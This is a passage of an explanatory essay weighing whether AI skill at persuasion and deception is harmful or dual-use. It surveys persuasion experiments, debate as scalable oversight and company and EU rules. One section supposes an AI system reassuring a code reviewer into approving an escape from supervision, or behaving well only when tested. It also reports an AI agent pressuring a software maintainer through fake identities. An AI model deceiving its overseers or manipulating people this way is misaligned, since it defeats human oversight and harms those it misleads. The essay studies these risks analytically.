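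The researchers treat this experiment as exploratory because they didn't register their plans in advance. When they compared only conversations in which the model would have been willing to argue either side, arguing against the theory still worked better, but the difference was barely significant.

A model that follows the rule can still mislead people by choosing which truths to tell. For example, someone who claims the Moon landing was faked can mention that NASA probably erased its original tapes of the first Moon walk, without adding that broadcasters kept copies. Even when GPT-4o was free to lie, most of its claims in favour of the theories were accurate. In the most accurate quarter of the standard model's conversations, belief still rose by 11.5 points.

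Rumours about new events are harder to rebut because few facts are available to counter them. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, studied people who held conspiracy beliefs about the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 or the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Within days of each event, some of these people discussed their belief with a language model. Their belief fell by about 7 points more than that of people who discussed something unrelated.

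In the Trump case, the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives. The model relied less on factual arguments than it does with older theories, and more on advice to wait for evidence. The researchers didn't test a model that argued for the conspiracies. Such a model could have invented the missing facts.

### More persuasive and less accurate

Political questions often have no agreed true answer, but researchers can still check the individual claims a persuader makes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models, and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. They rated 81% of them as accurate.

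The models were most persuasive when they offered many facts, or what looked like facts. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to tell stories or appeal to moral values worked less well.

The methods that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower.

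Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive methods:

| | Average conversation | Most persuasive methods |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Inaccurate claims | about 0.9 | about 6.6 |

A person talking to the most persuasive system would hear about seven times as many inaccurate claims and about three times as many accurate ones.

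The false claims may not have persuaded anyone. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive, just as Akbulut and colleagues found that more manipulative techniques often made no difference. But this instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it was a weak test. The researchers also found no sign that inaccurate claims persuaded people better than accurate ones after adjusting for the total number of claims. The inaccurate claims may appear because a model that has to produce 25 facts in a few minutes runs out of good ones.

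If falsehoods are only a by-product, a developer may be able to remove them without making a model much less persuasive. But people didn't seem to hold the false claims against the models. Alexander thought that argument from evidence favours the truth. These models argued from what looked like evidence, but people had little chance to check it during a short conversation.

### A quiz with right and wrong answers

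In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) compared honest and deceptive persuasion on questions with verifiable answers. People took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. A persuader in a chat window argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for succeeding. Quiz takers knew the advice might be unhelpful, but the rules forbade them to look anything up.

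Quiz takers went along with Claude 88.6% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 45.7% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. This gap overstates the advantage of arguing for the truth, because people who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right, so many would have chosen the right answer anyway. Claude's honest arguments raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points, and its deceptive ones lowered it by 15.1.

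Accuracy also had more room to fall than to rise, because only 29.8% of answers were wrong without a persuader. A gain of 12.2 points is equivalent to correcting 41% of those wrong answers, while a loss of 15.1 points is equivalent to overturning 22% of the right ones.

| Persuader | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Paid person | 26% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 22% |

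By this measure, both people and Claude were more persuasive when arguing for the truth. Whether Claude's greater skill favoured the truth depends on whether we compare them by points or by ratios. In points, it did, since the gap between the two columns is 19 for Claude and 15 for people. In ratios, it didn't, since Claude was about one and a half times as good as people at correcting wrong answers but nearly twice as good at overturning right ones.

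Claude may have been more persuasive than people partly because it sounded more certain. It used words such as "completely" and "totally" more often, and persuaders who used them more were more successful. A persuader can sound certain about a wrong answer as easily as about a right one.

With each question, quiz takers became about 1.6 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong answer from Claude, but their acceptance of right answers didn't clearly change. People who stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one later followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. A swindler who contacts each victim only once doesn't give them this chance to learn.

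### Persuaders with an opponent

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two models argue for different answers, and a judge decides between them. The method assumes that a lie is harder to defend than the truth when an opponent is there to expose it.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate with questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judge couldn't. Debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotes were genuine. For comparison, a single model, called a consultant, argued for one answer while the judge questioned it. The consultant could use the same quoting tool, and it argued for the wrong answer half the time.

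Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after talking to a consultant, and 60% with no help. Language model judges did so 76%, 54% and 48% of the time, respectively.

The researchers then made the models more persuasive, mainly by having each model write several arguments and using the one a judge would probably like best. With a language model as judge, this made debates more accurate and consultancy less accurate.

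More skilful debaters do not necessarily help the judge find the right answer. Khan and colleagues gave each debater two chess-style ratings, one for arguing for right answers (R) and one for arguing for wrong answers (W). When a model debates a copy of itself, the ratings imply that the judge will choose the right answer with probability 1/(1 + 10^((W − R)/400)). That is 50% if the ratings are equal, 64% if R is 100 points higher, and 76% if R is 200 points higher. If both ratings rise by 300 points, the probability does not change. Debates became more accurate with more persuasive models because their R exceeded their W by more.

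No opponent counters a consultant's extra skill. If he argues for the wrong answer, the judge has to think of the right question to expose him, whereas an opposing debater could quote the passage he left out. Both methods used the quoting tool, so it can't explain the difference between them. But debate may need something like it. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which his answer is right.

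The judges in this experiment lacked information, but they didn't have to follow arguments beyond their understanding. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, a paper from July 2026, argues that debate demands too much of judges. It also cites earlier reading experiments in which debate often did no better than simpler methods. It proposes instead that the models work together to reduce their disagreement to a simpler point that the judge can check.

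Other recent results are mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3%, based on their prior beliefs, to 57.6%. Weaker AI judges didn't benefit in the same way. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports better results for weak judges, at least when they assess a proposed answer for use in training. But it also cites a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared debate with three other games. Debate did best for a given difference in skill, but supervision failed more often in all four games as the supervised system became stronger. If debaters keep improving and judges don't, the benefit that Khan and colleagues found may not last.

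### Who can set the conditions?

These results conflict less than they seem, because the persuaders worked under different conditions. Suppose a dishonest roofer tells Mrs Okafor that her roof will collapse within a month. If she has only his word, he can sound as convincing as an honest roofer. A second roofer could point out that the beams are sound. If the first roofer were barred from making false statements, he could still truthfully mention a cracked tile, which might worry her. If she can have a surveyor inspect the roof, eloquence will help neither roofer much.

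Attackers try to avoid all of these conditions. The thief sets a midnight deadline in his insurance email so that the office manager won't ring the insurer, and he writes to her privately so that nobody will contradict him. Greater skill at persuasion probably helps him more than it would help a liar in a debate with verified quotes. Defenders can try to restore the missing conditions. For example, a bank can hold a large payment for a day and have someone telephone the customer.

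Any advantage that truth gives a persuader would also help only defenders who rely on the truth. It would not help a bot that poses as a victim to collect a scammer's account number.

Persuasive skill can change the balance between truth and falsehood even if it helps both equally. Suppose 1,000 people talk to a model that argues for a false theory, and 600 similar people talk to one that argues against it. If each conversation moves belief by 12 points, average belief in the theory across all 1,600 people rises by 3 points. If both models improve until each conversation moves belief by 20 points, it rises by 5. Greater skill increases the lead of whichever side reaches more people, so it favours the truth if honest assistants talk to far more people than swindlers' bots do.

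A truth rule on the most widely used models could therefore do a lot of good, but it wouldn't bind people who run their own models. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small, freely available model and used a second model to pick its most persuasive replies. This raised its effect on opinions from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

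## The argument for treating the skill as harmful by default

Someone can accept that poker, novels and scam-baiting are good uses of deception and still think that AI developers should keep a high level of the skill out of their models. The argument for doing so has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Deceiving or manipulating someone who has not agreed to it normally wrongs them.
2. The uses that people do agree to need only modest skill.
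3. Extra skill helps attackers more than defenders.
4. A highly skilled system could also mislead the people who oversee it.
5. So developers and regulators should presume that the skill is harmful.

The first premise is the act claim and the third is the balance claim. The second implies that we would lose little by restricting the skill. The fourth adds a danger that would exist even if no human misused the system. The argument does not depend on the use claim, because the skill could become dangerous even if its uses so far have been mostly good.

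Presuming that the skill is harmful shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who would have to show that a highly skilled deceiver was safe before releasing it. Sometimes this would be possible, for example if the system talked only to suspected scammers.

### Small wrongs and easy games

The first premise leaves open how serious the wrong is. A man who pretends to love a scarf his aunt knitted may slightly wrong her, but that wrong is too small to justify restricting a technology. If Shlomo Cohen is right that most manipulation is like a host's choice of soft music, much of it wrongs nobody.

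Defenders of the argument can limit the premise to influence that damages someone's judgement about a choice that matters to her. This narrower premise is hard to deny and still covers fraud, but they can no longer count every white lie and guilt trip as evidence that the skill is harmful.

Games, fiction and security tests support the second premise. Libratus could bluff without understanding its opponents, and Cicero won mainly through strategy. A novelist decides how the victim replies, and the hospital's phishing tests were already convincing enough. Scam-baiting takes more skill, but banks and the police could use a special system that the public can't access.

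Honest persuasion is a bigger problem for the premise. People who ask a model to help them stop smoking have agreed to let it persuade them, and they would benefit if it were very persuasive. If the training that makes it persuasive also makes it better at deception, limiting its skill at deception would limit that help too.

In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-4o lowered belief by about 12 points and the newer models by about 20. If greater skill explains the difference, a developer who had stopped at GPT-4o's level of skill would have given up roughly two-fifths of the benefit.

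### Are attackers short of skill?

The phishing experiments suggested that attackers gain more than defenders from well-written emails. This supports the third premise only if attackers need more skill than they have.

In the 2024 experiment, emails from experts and from an AI system already fooled about half of the people who got them. A thief with emails that good may care more about getting past the spam filter or moving the money before the bank notices, and better writing won't help him much with either.

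This objection works better for emails than for long conversations. A scammer who courts his victims for weeks has to remember details about their families, answer awkward questions and sound affectionate at any hour. Few people can do this well, and nobody can do it with 500 victims at once. A system that could do so would give scammers an ability they lack. Defenders could use the same system to pose as victims and get scammers to reveal their account numbers. One account number might save several victims, but only if banks acted on it quickly.

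### Misleading the people in charge

Suppose an engineer reviews code that an AI system has written. She reads its explanation, runs some tests and decides whether her firm should use the code. If the system can predict what would reassure her, it might get her to approve a change that lets it escape her supervision.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that an AI system with aims its developers didn't intend could also influence Priya's allies and most of the information she sees. The essay expresses doubt that the truth would win out, because people have a poor record of giving up a belief that trusted people around them share.

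Persuasion may not be the main danger, though. A system could hide a flaw in 5,000 lines of code without talking a reviewer into anything, and a reviewer who can test the code doesn't have to take the system's word for what it does. A system that can deceive the reviewer may also have no tendency to do so.

It is hard to know that a system has no tendency to deceive. Developers judge this by watching how it behaves, and a very good deceiver could behave well whenever it noticed that it was being tested. If a system is bad at deceiving, its developers can put more trust in what they see, even without knowing its aims.

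That is a good reason to measure how well a system can deceive its overseers, but a weaker reason to restrict skill at deception in general, because a system could be very good at hiding flaws in code and very bad at running a romance scam.

### AI against expert persuaders

How much attackers would gain also depends on how persuasive the best systems are. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared leading models with skilled people in 18,978 text conversations. In the first three of their four experiments, participants rated their support for a British policy from 0 to 100, talked to a person or a model that argued for it, without being told which, and then rated their support again.

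The researchers recruited strong opponents, including 19 professional canvassers, 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions), and 87 of the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters chose the topics and averaged eight hours of paid research. The table compares each group's effect with that of a chat about something unrelated.

| Persuader | Change in support (points) |
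|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

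The models seem to have won by writing more. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared within a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers slowed the models down and shortened their replies to match, the models did no better than the coached debaters, and their checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted success better than the number of accurate claims. This gives liars, who can invent claims, an advantage over honest persuaders, who have to make sure every claim is true.

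However, the researchers told the models to provide information, not to deceive or manipulate anyone. The experiments show that models are good at persuasion in general, and a system can persuade well without finding anyone's psychological weaknesses.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the model by 21.3 pence.

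Most of the effect on opinions faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who answered, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

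The paper's conclusion has also become more cautious. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, quotes the June version's claim that AI beat the most expert people the researchers "could recruit". The revised version limits this claim to text conversations and the experts the researchers tested, and adds that salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better.

### Why the effects are hard to find elsewhere

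In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Few people will discuss housing policy with a stranger for 14 minutes unless someone pays them. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, a campaign would pay $48 to $75 for each voter it persuaded with language models, compared with $100 by traditional methods.

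A campaign with $1 million could therefore persuade between 13,000 and 21,000 voters instead of 10,000. The difference could decide a close election, but it is smaller than one might expect from the experiments.

Adverts can also reach far more people than conversations can. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) quotes David Rand, a professor at Cornell University, as saying that a conversation with a chatbot had three to four times the effect of watching a standard political advert. If the true figure is four, but a campaign can show its advert to 100 people for every one who will talk to its chatbot, the advert has 25 times the total effect.

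In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments. Linch guesses that AI is somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion, defined very broadly to include building relationships and inventing new ideologies. Linch also objects that people who give away pennies in a study may behave differently with larger sums.

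The lack of visible effects is better evidence about politics than about fraud. If chatbots were swinging elections, campaigns and pollsters would have a strong reason to look for the cause. A woman who loses her savings to an online boyfriend may never learn that he was a program, so her case would look like ordinary fraud.

The fading of beliefs also matters less in fraud. A political campaign needs a belief to last until polling day, but the thief who sends the insurance email needs the office manager's belief to last only until she types her password. The donation experiment is closer to the thief's situation, because participants decided what to give soon after the conversation.

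### Three ways to get attention

Users of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView post an opinion and invite others to change it, so anyone who replies already has their attention. Linch describes a covert experiment in which researchers from Zurich used GPT-4o to run accounts on the forum. The accounts ranked in the 98th percentile of users for changing people's minds. Between them, they posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

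Users had invited arguments, but they hadn't agreed to be moved by the suffering of an invented victim. Linch thinks the deceit makes the experiment more realistic, since people who use AI to cause harm won't follow research ethics either. But the result doesn't show how much the invented identities helped.

OpenAI had put GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile in its own test on a similar task. The two figures are hard to compare because OpenAI had contractors rate the arguments, while the accounts on Reddit had to change readers' minds.

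A persuader may also need only one person's attention. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer. A maintainer decides which changes go into a program that thousands of other programs may depend on.

People have already used this method without AI. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years gaining the trust of the maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, while other accounts, probably fake, complained that he was too slow. Jia Tan then became a maintainer and hid a back door in the software. An engineer discovered the back door in 2024. An AI agent that could do the same work cheaply could approach hundreds of maintainers at once.

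A company with a popular chatbot already has an audience. Daily Maverick's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026) gives an invented example in which a chatbot mentions that a user has averaged only 5.4 hours of sleep, links this to stress in her relationship, recommends a new drug and offers to book an appointment. If the drug's maker has paid for the recommendation and the chatbot doesn't disclose this, she has no reason to distrust it as she would an advert. In the earlier experiment with advisers, a hidden goal was enough to make people switch to a harmful purchase about twice as often.

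Outsiders can also influence what chatbots recommend, and can do so honestly. Marketplace reports that chatbots seemed unable to answer voters' questions about an election for a Denver-area transport board. One candidate got profiles on the election website Ballotpedia for himself and his opponents, so that the chatbots would have a record of the race.

### The argument for calling the skill dual-use

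People who call the skill dual-use can also set out their argument in steps:

1. The ability behind deception and manipulation has substantial good uses.
2. Nobody knows how to remove only the part of it that attackers use.
3. Attackers can get much of the skill elsewhere.
4. Rules about conduct can prevent many of the harmful uses directly.
5. So developers should keep the ability and restrict what people do with it.

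Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots campaigners compete with richer rivals. A critic can reply that a charity needs persuasion, not deception, and that most good uses of deception are specialised or need little skill. But if persuasion and deception rely on the same ability, restricting it would also hurt the charity, and that harm counts against restriction.

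That honest persuasion and manipulation draw on the same ability is also a reason for caution. If nobody can separate the two, a developer who releases an excellent honest persuader also releases an excellent manipulator. The comparison with dangerous pathogens supports limiting access to the skill more than removing it, because governments let approved laboratories work with these pathogens.

The third premise has some support, since researchers have made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as GPT-4o. But the best models may be well ahead of the ones thieves can run themselves, and even a year's delay would give banks time to introduce more checks on large payments. When developers each excuse themselves by pointing to the others, they also make the skill easier to find.

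Rules about conduct are hard to enforce when nobody sees the conduct. Thousands of people see a false claim on a billboard, but as Daily Maverick points out, only the user sees what a chatbot tells her in private. The company that runs the chatbot can usually monitor it, and fraud leaves a trail of payments, but if a thief runs his own model, investigators have only the payments to follow.

The two arguments differ most on what would happen if one developer restricted its model. If thieves could easily switch to an equally good model, the restriction would mostly hurt honest users. If thieves had to use a much worse one, the restriction could be worthwhile even though honest users far outnumber them.

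### How mostly harmless uses can do net harm

An example with invented numbers shows why it isn't enough to count the good uses. Suppose that people use a model's skill at deception and manipulation in a million conversations:

| Use | Conversations | Average effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games and fiction | 950,000 | +$1 | +$950,000 |
| Security training and scam-baiting | 49,000 | +$10 | +$490,000 |
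| Fraud | 1,000 | −$3,000 | −$3,000,000 |
| All uses | 1,000,000 | | −$1,560,000 |

Only one conversation in a thousand is fraudulent, but the net effect is a loss of $1.56 million, counting the victims' losses but not the thieves' gains. The benefits and losses would balance if the average fraud cost its victim $1,440. A developer therefore can't show that the skill does more good than harm by pointing out that 99.9% of its uses are harmless.

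Net harm doesn't show that the developer should remove the skill, either. Suppose a filter blocks 80% of the frauds and 5% of the good uses. The remaining good uses are worth $1,368,000 and the remaining frauds cost $600,000, for a net gain of $768,000, compared with zero if the developer removed the skill entirely.

This assumes that thieves give up when the model refuses. Now suppose that half of the blocked frauds go ahead with another model, while honest users who lose access go without:

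| Policy | Total if thieves give up | Total if half of the blocked frauds go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −$1,560,000 | −$1,560,000 |
| Use the filter | +$768,000 | −$432,000 |
| Remove the skill | $0 | −$1,500,000 |

In the second case, removing the skill is barely better than doing nothing. The filter is the best policy in both cases, but only because it distinguishes most thieves from most honest users.

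### Rules about ability, conduct and outcomes

Developers and lawmakers can target what a system is able to do, what it or its users do, or the harm that results. OpenAI has moved from the first approach towards the second.

In 2023, OpenAI made persuasion one of four categories in its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking dangerous capabilities. The others were cybersecurity, chemical, biological and similar weapons, and models' ability to act autonomously. The highest level of persuasion, "critical", was defined by ability. A model would reach it if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

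The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dropped persuasion and tracks only three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through three measures that concern conduct: its Model Spec, limits on political campaigning, and investigations into misuse.

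Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a wider issue for society and regulators. Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI should not have dropped the persuasion category entirely.

Persuasion has since partly returned to OpenAI's policies. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. The new policy lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyber attacks, weapons and loss of control. But it sets no levels for harmful manipulation, because OpenAI thinks monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand.

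The policy's examples of harmful manipulation are campaigns aimed at public opinion, such as influence operations and election interference. They don't include fraud against individuals. Losses of $1 billion count as severe if they come from a single incident. A hundred thousand frauds of $10,000 each would total the same amount, but each might count as a separate incident.

OpenAI treats deception of its own staff differently, because its levels for loss of control depend partly on ability. A model reaches the second level if, among other things, it can reliably evade several detection methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning.

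Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite of OpenAI and announced a new threshold for manipulation in September 2025. Under the April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this threshold, which Google calls exploratory, if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and severe harm could reasonably result. The threshold concerns a model's ability, but Google sets it according to the harm that ability would likely cause.

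Google recommends protecting a model that is very skilled at manipulation from theft as strongly as one that could greatly assist cyber attacks. It argues against more expensive protection because manipulation would cause harm more slowly and society could defend itself. Google therefore gives some weight to the claim that manipulation favors attackers, but less than someone who thinks defenders cannot respond effectively.

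A single threshold may also be hard to apply. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports that in Google DeepMind's experiments, a model's success in one area did not predict its success in another. A model might be good at manipulating people about investments but not about vitamins. Google has a separate threshold for models that might be able to get around basic oversight, so, like OpenAI, it treats deception of overseers as a matter of ability.

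Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation, with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A poker program or a phishing test would normally be legal under this article, because neither does significant harm.

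The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice applies earlier. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act, and those who sign must assess harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. This includes the risk that a model greatly improves someone's ability to deceive or manipulate large numbers of people.

| Rule | Main target |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 framework | Ability to persuade |
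| OpenAI since April 2025 | Conduct of models and users |
| OpenAI's 2026 policy, on loss of control | Ability to deceive overseers |
| Google's manipulation threshold | Ability, set by the likely outcome |
| Article 5 of the AI Act | Conduct that causes or is likely to cause significant harm |
| The EU's Code of Practice | Risks from ability, assessed in advance |

The paid recommendation of a sleeping pill could fall outside all of these. It doesn't threaten an election or risk severe harm on a large scale, and if the pill is merely overpriced, Article 5 probably doesn't apply. Ordinary consumer law may protect the user better, because EU rules on unfair commercial practices already restrict hidden advertising, whether a person or a chatbot recommends the product.
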